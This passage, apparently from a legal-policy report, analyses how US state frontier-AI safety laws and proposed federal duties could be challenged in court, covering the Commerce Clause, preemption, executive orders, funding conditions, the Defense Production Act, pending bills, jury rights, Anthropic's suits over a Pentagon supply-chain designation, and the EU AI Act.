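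*Paxton* offers only indirect support, because it was a First Amendment case and the Court didn't consider interstate commerce. A closer precedent is *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014). Deaf viewers wanted CNN to caption its online videos under California law, and CNN argued that this would regulate its website nationwide. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that CNN could probably offer Californians a different version of the site.

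New York's federal courts are in a different circuit, the Second. In *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law similar to the one in *Pataki* and predicted that the internet would soon count as a subject that needs a single national rule. A developer suing over the RAISE Act would cite *Dean*, and New York would answer that the prediction was wrong and that *Ross* has undermined the court's reasoning.

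The point about location technology fits some AI rules better than others. A company can show New Yorkers a different chatbot warning, but it can't train the same model to different safety standards for different states. Once it adopts a safety framework, it has to follow it for the whole model. Frontier developers can therefore correctly argue that one state's rules affect their work everywhere. After *Ross*, that argument is no longer enough by itself to defeat a state law, because the pig farmers who lost that case could say the same about their barns.

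xAI argued in its Colorado suit that the state's discrimination law reaches too far because it applies to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). No court ruled on the claim. The most relevant decision on a disclosure law comes from the California climate litigation. In February 2025, Judge Wright dismissed the Chamber of Commerce's claim that the climate laws unlawfully burdened interstate commerce, even though they cover large companies from any state that do business in California. The Chamber's later success in the Ninth Circuit depended on free speech.

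### Weighing burdens against benefits

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the label would show where it came from. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000 to handle a crop worth about $700,000. The Supreme Court held that Arizona's interest in its reputation for good melons did not justify that burden.

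The justices in *Ross* split on two questions about this test. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against a moral benefit such as preventing cruelty, but the other six thought they could. Five justices, including Barrett, thought the pork producers had described a substantial burden, and four didn't. The producers lost despite having a majority on each question, because Barrett agreed with them about the burden but thought judges couldn't weigh it against the moral benefit.

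A developer can therefore still bring a *Pike* claim. Frontier safety laws aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which governments routinely value in dollars, so a court might find the claim easier to weigh than the one in *Ross*, though that would not necessarily help the developer.

### A developer with no office in New York

A Texas developer that earns $600 million a year and sells subscriptions to New Yorkers isn't exempt from New York law just because it has no office in the state. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court dropped its rule that a state could require a business to collect sales tax only if the business had a physical presence there. A company that sells online to a state's residents can also expect to follow that state's consumer laws.

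There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what it costs to comply with the RAISE Act, so the figures here are assumptions. Eight full-time employees at $400,000 each would cost $3.2 million a year, and outside lawyers and testers might add $800,000. The total of $4 million, or about 0.7% of revenue, would pay for writing and following a framework, assessing models and being ready to report an incident within 72 hours.

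The law's benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, and the table shows how much the law would have to reduce that chance each year to be worth $4 million. The smaller catastrophe just reaches the statute's threshold for property damage, and the larger one kills 10,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million. Because *Pike* refers to local benefits, the last column counts only New York's share of the harm. This assumes that the harm falls evenly across the US population, about 6% of which lives in New York.

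| Catastrophe | Total harm | Yearly reduction needed, counting all the harm | Yearly reduction needed, counting only New York's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage at the threshold | $1 billion | 1 in 250 | 1 in 15 |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

Nobody can measure whether a publishing requirement reduces the risk from one company by 1 in 25,000. Under *Pike*, that uncertainty mostly hurts the developer, which has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. Under strict scrutiny in a free speech case, it hurts the state, which has to justify its law. This is one reason free speech claims threaten the safety laws more than Commerce Clause claims do.

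The state still can't rely on a safety benefit that evidence disproves. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long lorries. The ban cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year, and trial evidence showed that the longer lorries were about as safe as the shorter ones Iowa allowed. A developer would need similar evidence, for example that companies with published frameworks have as many serious incidents as companies without them. Such evidence would be hard to find because there are so few companies and incidents.

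The New York, California and Illinois laws overlap heavily, so if the developer has already paid $4 million to comply with New York's, California's might add only $400,000 for separate filings and legal advice. Illinois's might add $2 million from 2028, mostly for the audit. The total would be $6.4 million, or about 1.1% of revenue. In *Ross*, the pork producers alleged that California's rule would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2%, but four justices didn't consider that a substantial burden.

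The order of the laws also affects the calculation. California's law took effect a year before New York's will, so the developer will already have a framework, and New York will add only the smaller cost. A court judging the RAISE Act should look at what that Act adds, which makes each new law based on California's easier to defend than the first.

Not every difference between the states would matter to a judge:

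- **Deadlines.** A developer can meet all three states' deadlines for incident reports by following the shortest.
- **Wording.** New York asks for a more detailed framework than California, but the developer can publish one detailed document everywhere.
- **The audit.** Illinois asks for something the others don't, which costs money but doesn't stop the developer from obeying the other states.
- **Contradictory rules.** If one state ordered a model to refuse all questions about viruses and another ordered it to answer them for medical researchers, the developer would need two versions. None of the three laws does this.

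In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on lorries because it conflicted with an Arkansas law requiring straight ones. A driver crossing between the two states might have had to stop and change them. The Court ruled against Illinois even though it normally defers to states on road safety. States can avoid such conflicts over AI by copying each other's laws. Conflicts could arise if states set their own limits on dangerous capabilities, particularly if a developer had to change the model itself and could not just restrict access in one state.

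Critics of state regulation often say that companies face a patchwork of laws. *The Patchwork Myth*, a Commonplace opinion article that opposes federal preemption, cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found that only 33 of the 276 AI laws states enacted between 2023 and 2025 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. A count of laws or bills doesn't show whether their combined burden is real, or how a particular law affects interstate trade, which is what courts consider.

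### What the executive order set in motion

President Trump's executive order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relies partly on the patchwork argument. The text, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders and calls for one minimally burdensome national standard. Until Congress passes one, the order gives federal agencies a series of tasks:

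| Who | Task | Deadline in the order | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | Set up on 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 90 days | Missed the 11 March deadline; no list appears to be public |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days | Rules on that money still missing on 30 September |
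| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output | 90 days | Proposed a statement on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | The deadline depends on the missing list |

The White House also had to draft a law for Congress. The order says this draft should leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but it does not list laws on catastrophic risk among these exceptions.

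The frontier laws are plausible targets. The Commerce Department must look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists SB 53, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act among those it might identify. The order itself mentioned only Colorado's law.

The Attorney General chairs the AI Litigation Task Force, the Associate Attorney General is vice-chair, and the other members come from offices such as the Solicitor General's, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The task force's founding memo gives three grounds for challenging a state law: it burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported.

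The Task Force had not filed a lawsuit by March 2026, according to Mondaq. In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* describes as its first intervention against a state AI law. The department didn't tell Axios whether the filing was part of the Task Force's work. In August, it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The Associate Attorney General signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026), which suggests the Task Force may have been involved. Neither filing concerned a law on catastrophic risk, and the Colorado complaint relied on equal protection rather than interstate commerce.

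The federal government can sue states to protect its own interests, and it has often done so when a state law conflicted with a federal one. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, therefore goes a little too far in saying that without action by Congress the President has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws (MS NOW, *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*). It is less clear whether the federal government can sue over the dormant Commerce Clause without a statute authorising the suit, since companies can bring that claim themselves. If a court allowed such a suit, the Task Force would have to pass the same tests as a developer, and after *Ross* it would probably lose.

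### Why an executive order isn't enough

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as when it barred states from regulating airline prices and routes. It can also do so by implication, if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress has regulated a subject so completely that it left no room for states.

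An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse to follow a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling. That ruling required the United States to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens. The Court reasoned that no statute or treaty gave the President the power to turn the ruling into domestic law.

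Federal officers' enforcement preferences don't preempt state law either. The Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the priorities of federal officers. Executive Order 14365 mostly respects these limits. It tells agencies to act consistently with applicable law and doesn't declare any state law void. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* therefore advises companies that state laws remain fully enforceable until a court or Congress says otherwise.

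### Conflict with existing federal law

The Task Force would have a stronger case if it could identify a federal statute that SB 53 contradicts, but no federal statute regulates the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Federal export controls come closest to a conflict. If a state ordered a developer to publish technical details that federal law forbids it to share with foreigners, the developer couldn't obey both. All three frontier laws avoid this by letting developers redact material that bears on national security. Companies might also cite Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it has little to do with a developer's report about its own model.

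The government could argue that it has deliberately chosen to leave AI unregulated, and that state rules defeat this choice. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Congress had ended federal control of oil prices, and oil companies said this also stopped Puerto Rico from controlling petrol prices. The Court unanimously held that a lack of federal regulation preempts state law only if a statute shows that Congress wanted the subject left unregulated.

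Congress has considered banning state AI laws but declined to do so. The Senate voted 99–1 against one attempt in 2025, and sponsors withdrew another from a defence bill, according to Commonplace. A failed bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants, and it cannot displace a state law.

### Foreign affairs

A President has more independent power over foreign policy than over domestic policy. The order describes AI as a race with adversaries for supremacy, so the government could argue that state rules interfere with how it conducts that race.

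The best precedent for this theory is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law that made insurers publish details of policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The President had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims through a voluntary fund, and the Court held 5–4 that California was interfering with those agreements.

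SB 53 doesn't involve foreign governments or their citizens' past wrongs, and no international agreement guarantees American developers freedom from safety rules. In *Medellín*, the Court also described the power it had recognised in *Garamendi* as a narrow power for agreements that settle claims. Almost any state law about an important industry affects American competitiveness, so a general wish to beat China can't be enough to override state law. The first Trump administration made a broad foreign affairs argument against California's joint carbon market with Quebec, and a federal trial judge rejected it in 2020.

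The theory would be stronger if the President signed an agreement with another country on how developers report incidents or keep model details secret, and a state imposed a requirement inconsistent with it. Even then, the government would have to show that the agreement could bind states without approval from Congress.

### Action by the FTC or FCC

An agency can preempt state law only by using power that Congress gave it. The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as a proposal on 29 November.

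The FTC's theory is that a model must sometimes give false answers to comply with a state's discrimination law, which would deceive customers in violation of federal law. Mondaq notes that commentators call this theory untested. Even if a court accepted it, it would do little against the frontier safety laws, because those laws don't require a model to change its answers. They also forbid developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with the federal ban on deception.

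Courts would give the statement little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a rule that its approval of a drug's label overrode state law. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that view, partly because the agency had given states no chance to comment. The FTC has asked for comments, but an earlier case also limits its power over states. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside an FTC rule against state restrictions on opticians because Congress had not given the agency power over states acting as governments.

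The FCC is in a weaker position. It regulates communications such as telephone, radio and cable services, and a company that trains a model doesn't provide one of these merely because customers reach the model over the internet. Recent cases suggest that the agency can't stop states from regulating where it lacks the power to regulate. The FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband companies and then tried to bar states from writing their own rules, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The Second Circuit used similar reasoning in 2024 to uphold a New York law requiring cheap broadband for poor households. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard for AI models, New York would probably cite both decisions.

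### Conditions on federal money

The government can also offer states money to drop their laws. The order targets the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion remained by September 2026, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The order would deny states with onerous AI laws only the money meant for purposes other than building networks, such as training workers or connecting clinics.

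Conditions on federal funding have to meet several requirements. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition was clear and related to safe travel. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress couldn't threaten all of a state's existing Medicaid funding to make the state expand the programme, since no state could realistically refuse. Congress set the conditions in both cases. When President Trump tried in 2017 to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, the Ninth Circuit held that he couldn't add a condition Congress hadn't approved.

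The broadband condition looks vulnerable under those cases. Congress didn't mention AI regulation when it created the programme, and a law about reporting stolen model weights has little to do with rural broadband. The government could reply that AI services need fast networks and that the statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over the remaining money. But the order applies the condition only to the extent federal law allows, and that extent may be small.

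The threat of losing broadband money could still influence states without reaching a court. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 a year earlier. It found no simple link between whether a state enacted a law and how much broadband money it had at stake. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the order. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money in November but told the Commerce Department that the grant's vague terms don't override its laws. Even if a state loses the money, its AI law remains in force, so a developer couldn't use the funding condition as a defence to a penalty.

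### The White House Accord and federal reporting

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, doesn't displace state law either. Its commitments are voluntary, and a company can't release itself from state law by making a promise to the President. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

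The Accord could affect a lawsuit indirectly. A developer might argue that voluntary audits make the Illinois audit unnecessary. That argument would help a free speech claim if the state must consider less restrictive options. But a company that already pays an outside auditor would find it harder to argue that the Illinois requirement heavily burdens interstate commerce.

SB 53 combines federal and state rules more directly, by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard on incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards address catastrophic risk and are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this option must tell the office, and it violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal standard. It doesn't have to report to California unless the federal standard requires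 it.

A guidance document can qualify, so Congress doesn't have to act first. Standards developed from the Accord might qualify if they cover incident reporting in enough detail, though California decides whether to accept them. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports. The arrangement also weakens a Commerce Clause challenge, because California has already offered to give up its separate reporting system once a comparable national one exists.

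No pending bill has changed the states' position yet. The leading one, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred new state duties on developers in the main areas that the three safety laws cover, but Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors now wants to preserve stricter state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. If Congress expressly preserved stricter state rules, it could end most of the Commerce Clause argument, because Congress can authorise states to burden interstate trade in ways they couldn't on their own.

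## What objections would a duty imposed by the federal government face?

A federal duty would be much safer from challenge if Congress wrote it into a law on frontier AI than if an agency derived it from an older statute. An agency has to show that Congress gave it the power to impose the duty and that it had good reasons for doing so. A clear statute would remove most objections on those grounds, but a developer could still object on the basis of free speech, property rights and the right to a jury. Congress has not passed such a law. The only binding reporting duty the federal government has placed on frontier developers ended in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

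### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

President Biden created that duty on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that until the department chose its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California, New York and Illinois later used the 10²⁶ threshold in their laws.

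A President can't impose duties on companies by order alone, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. The Act is best known for letting the President put military orders ahead of civilian ones, but it also lets the President demand reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A company that wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had started using this power on AI developers.

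In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent the company follow-up questions.

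Critics argued that the Act didn't authorise these obligations, because Congress wrote it to make sure the country could produce what it needed for defence, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. In their view, the government would learn little about whether industry can supply the army by testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist grow a virus.

The government could reasonably have answered that Commerce has surveyed industries under the Act for decades, and that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The military also has an interest in knowing how reliable and secure these models are before it depends on them. The government would probably have won a case about reports, but it would have had much more trouble defending the use of the same provision to stop a company from releasing a model, because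 the provision only authorises it to collect information.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce never finalised the rule. Trump's 2026 order on advanced models, number 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation, so it gives developers little to challenge. A later President could try to revive mandatory reporting without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

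### What an agency would have to prove

A developer suing over a revived rule would first argue that the agency lacked statutory authority to issue it. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned an agency that made herring boats pay for the government observers they carried, although the statute didn't say they had to. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. They can consider the agency's expertise but don't have to accept its interpretation.

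In *Loper Bright*, the Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, in which case judges only check that the agency has stayed within its limits. "Necessary or appropriate" is the sort of phrase that gives discretion, so Commerce could argue that Congress let it decide which reports it needs. If Congress passed a law telling Commerce to collect red-team results from frontier developers, challengers would have almost no grounds to dispute Commerce's authority.

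The major questions doctrine could be a bigger obstacle for more ambitious rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used provision to push power companies away from coal. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of such economic and political importance. Collecting reports from a dozen companies is probably not important enough to need that permission, but requiring a licence for every frontier model probably is, and nothing in the Defense Production Act clearly permits it.

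It is uncertain how strongly the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that it shouldn't apply there at all, but he wrote only for himself. In February 2026, the Court ruled that an emergency powers law didn't let President Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The ruling suggests that AI rules based on emergency powers may also be vulnerable. One part of Biden's order, which made cloud companies report on foreign customers, rested on a declared emergency over cyberattacks, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

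An agency with enough authority still has to act reasonably. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. A developer could challenge the 10²⁶ threshold on this ground. If some of the most capable models now take less computing than that, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported on 4 December, Commerce would have to explain why computing is still a good measure of danger.

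The Commerce Department could probably justify a computing threshold despite incomplete data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission relax its limits on media ownership despite gaps in the data, because the agency had acknowledged the gaps and made a reasonable prediction. Commerce could say that it chose computing because a company can calculate it before training starts, and promise to review the threshold every year.

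Congress doesn't have to explain its choices this way. If a statute set the threshold at 10²⁶, a court would uphold it as long as someone could imagine a rational basis for it, unless the law also burdened a constitutional right such as free speech.

Congress can leave the details to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for failing this test since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. An instruction to prevent unreasonable risks of mass casualties would almost certainly pass.

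### The three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), lawmakers had proposed three serious frontier AI bills by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status | Distinctive feature | Objection most likely to succeed |
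|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Private organisations, licensed by the government, review developers | Compelled speech, if developers must publish predictions about risk |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | The government must approve a model before release | Prior restraint |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside developers, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Taking of property or unreasonable search |

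The objections in the last column are constitutional, so Congress can address them only by rewriting the duty, not by stating more clearly that it intends to impose it.

### Private auditors and the FRONTIER Act

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Most of these resemble duties in the state laws. A federal law would face the same free speech objection as SB 53 if it made developers publish opinions about how a catastrophe might happen, since the First Amendment limits Congress as much as California. The sponsors could avoid most of this objection by having developers send those opinions to the regulator and publish only their test results.

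The audits also raise the issue of how much government power a private organisation can exercise. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, says the bill sets one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licenses competing organisations to check whether developers meet it. The government can revoke a checker's licence if its work proves unreliable.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Private organisations can still help a regulator that supervises them and makes the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court let a private company calculate how much money the phone subsidy fund needed, because the Federal Communications Commission could change its figures. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was stricter in *Alpine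 Securities v. FINRA* (2024), holding that a private body that polices stockbrokers probably couldn't expel a firm before a government agency had reviewed the decision.

It should therefore be lawful for an auditor to inspect a developer and report to the under secretary who would run the system. The bill would be vulnerable to challenge if a bad report automatically stopped a release, or if an auditor could decide what counts as adequate and no official could overrule it.

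The strongest power would belong to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer would object that it had no chance to respond first. But in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine immediately if it endangered the public, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to intervene before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could provide them, but acting before a hearing would be harder to justify without an emergency.

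The FRONTIER Act came from a June discussion draft that also contained a ban on state laws about how companies build models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, named AB 2013 among the laws the ban would displace. If Congress enacted the ban, xAI would probably not need to continue its suit over training-data summaries.

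### Approval, evaluators and limits on capability

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. That might make it easier for developers to challenge decisions in court, because a company could contest a regulator's refusal of its application but has no formal decision to appeal when it delays a release at officials' request. The bill would also settle the major questions problem, because Congress would have clearly authorised a licensing system. It would still face the prior restraint objection, so its chances would depend on whether it gave the regulator clear standards and a short deadline.

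The SAFE AI Act's provision on evaluators inside companies is its most vulnerable. Adding a licensing system would make the evaluators' presence easier to defend, but would expose the bill to the same prior restraint objection as the MONITOR Act. The bill should also specify who pays the evaluators. In *Loper Bright*, the fishing companies disputed having to pay for observers, not having to carry them.

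Limits on how fast capabilities grow would be unusual, because they could stop a company from training a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The regulator would have to decide how to measure capability, and two reasonable tests could give very different results. For example, a model might improve by 5% on a science exam while doubling the length of software tasks it can finish. If the statute left "capability" undefined, judges would decide what it meant, so Congress should define it or expressly give that job to the regulator. The regulator would also have to justify its limit with evidence. A developer would probably do better challenging a particular limit as arbitrary than challenging the regulator's power to set limits at all.

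### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered a hedge fund manager to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the agency was seeking money to punish him and its claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

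The Court left an exception for some duties that exist only because Congress created them. It did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury trial for breaking workplace safety rules. A fine for filing an incident report late would resemble the fines in *Atlas Roofing*, because no such claim existed before the statute. But lying about catastrophic risk would resemble fraud, so a developer fined for it could insist on a jury.

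A fine for protecting model weights badly is harder to classify. The Federal Communications Commission's fines against phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data raise a similar question. In April 2025, the federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T, comparing the violation to ordinary negligence. Appeals courts in New York and Washington, D.C., upheld fines against Verizon and T-Mobile later that year. Under the communications statute, a company can refuse to pay, wait for the Justice Department to sue, and then have a jury trial. The New York and Washington courts thought this satisfied the right to a jury trial, but the New Orleans court disagreed because the agency had already found AT&T liable.

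The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases, but a law on frontier AI doesn't have to depend on how the Court rules. Congress can require the regulator to sue in federal court for any fine, which takes longer but gives the developer a jury from the start. Orders to suspend a model are less affected, because the right recognised in *Jarkesy* concerns money penalties. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts, so it doesn't threaten penalties that California, New York or Illinois seek there.

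### Anthropic's suits against the Defense Department

The most important litigation so far between a frontier developer and the federal government concerns a military contract. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to make its Claude models available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

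Three days later, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department issued formal designations under two statutes in March, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
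| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in place | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

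In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond. She also held that the statute covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

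Lin called the designation arbitrary as well. The department justified it with only a four-page memo and changed its explanation during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation, then dropped that claim and warned about future updates. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat implied the military needed Claude.

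Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the department could still choose another supplier.

The judges in Washington interpreted a broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, so the company's motives didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case involved a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

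Katsas's interpretation seems very broad, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic says the interpretation turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it.

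These cases offer little guidance on whether Congress could impose a general safety duty. The designation affected one company and concerned what the government buys, while a safety law would apply to every large developer, with or without a government contract. The designation also penalised Anthropic for keeping safeguards, whereas a safety law would require safeguards. Retaliation would be much harder to prove against a statute, because courts rarely strike down a general law over the legislators' motives.

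The cases would be more useful to a developer that saw an order under one of the three bills as punishment for its opinions. The government would cite the Washington ruling. The judges there refused in April to pause the designation because they didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's argument would be weaker if the order concerned a model on sale to the public.

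## How can developers challenge their obligations under the EU AI Act?

A developer usually has to wait until the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a decision that concerns it. The developer then has just over two months to ask the EU courts to annul that decision. It can't sue over the Act in advance, as xAI did over AB 2013. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have brought a case about the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission reportedly plans to open its first formal investigations, into Anthropic and OpenAI.

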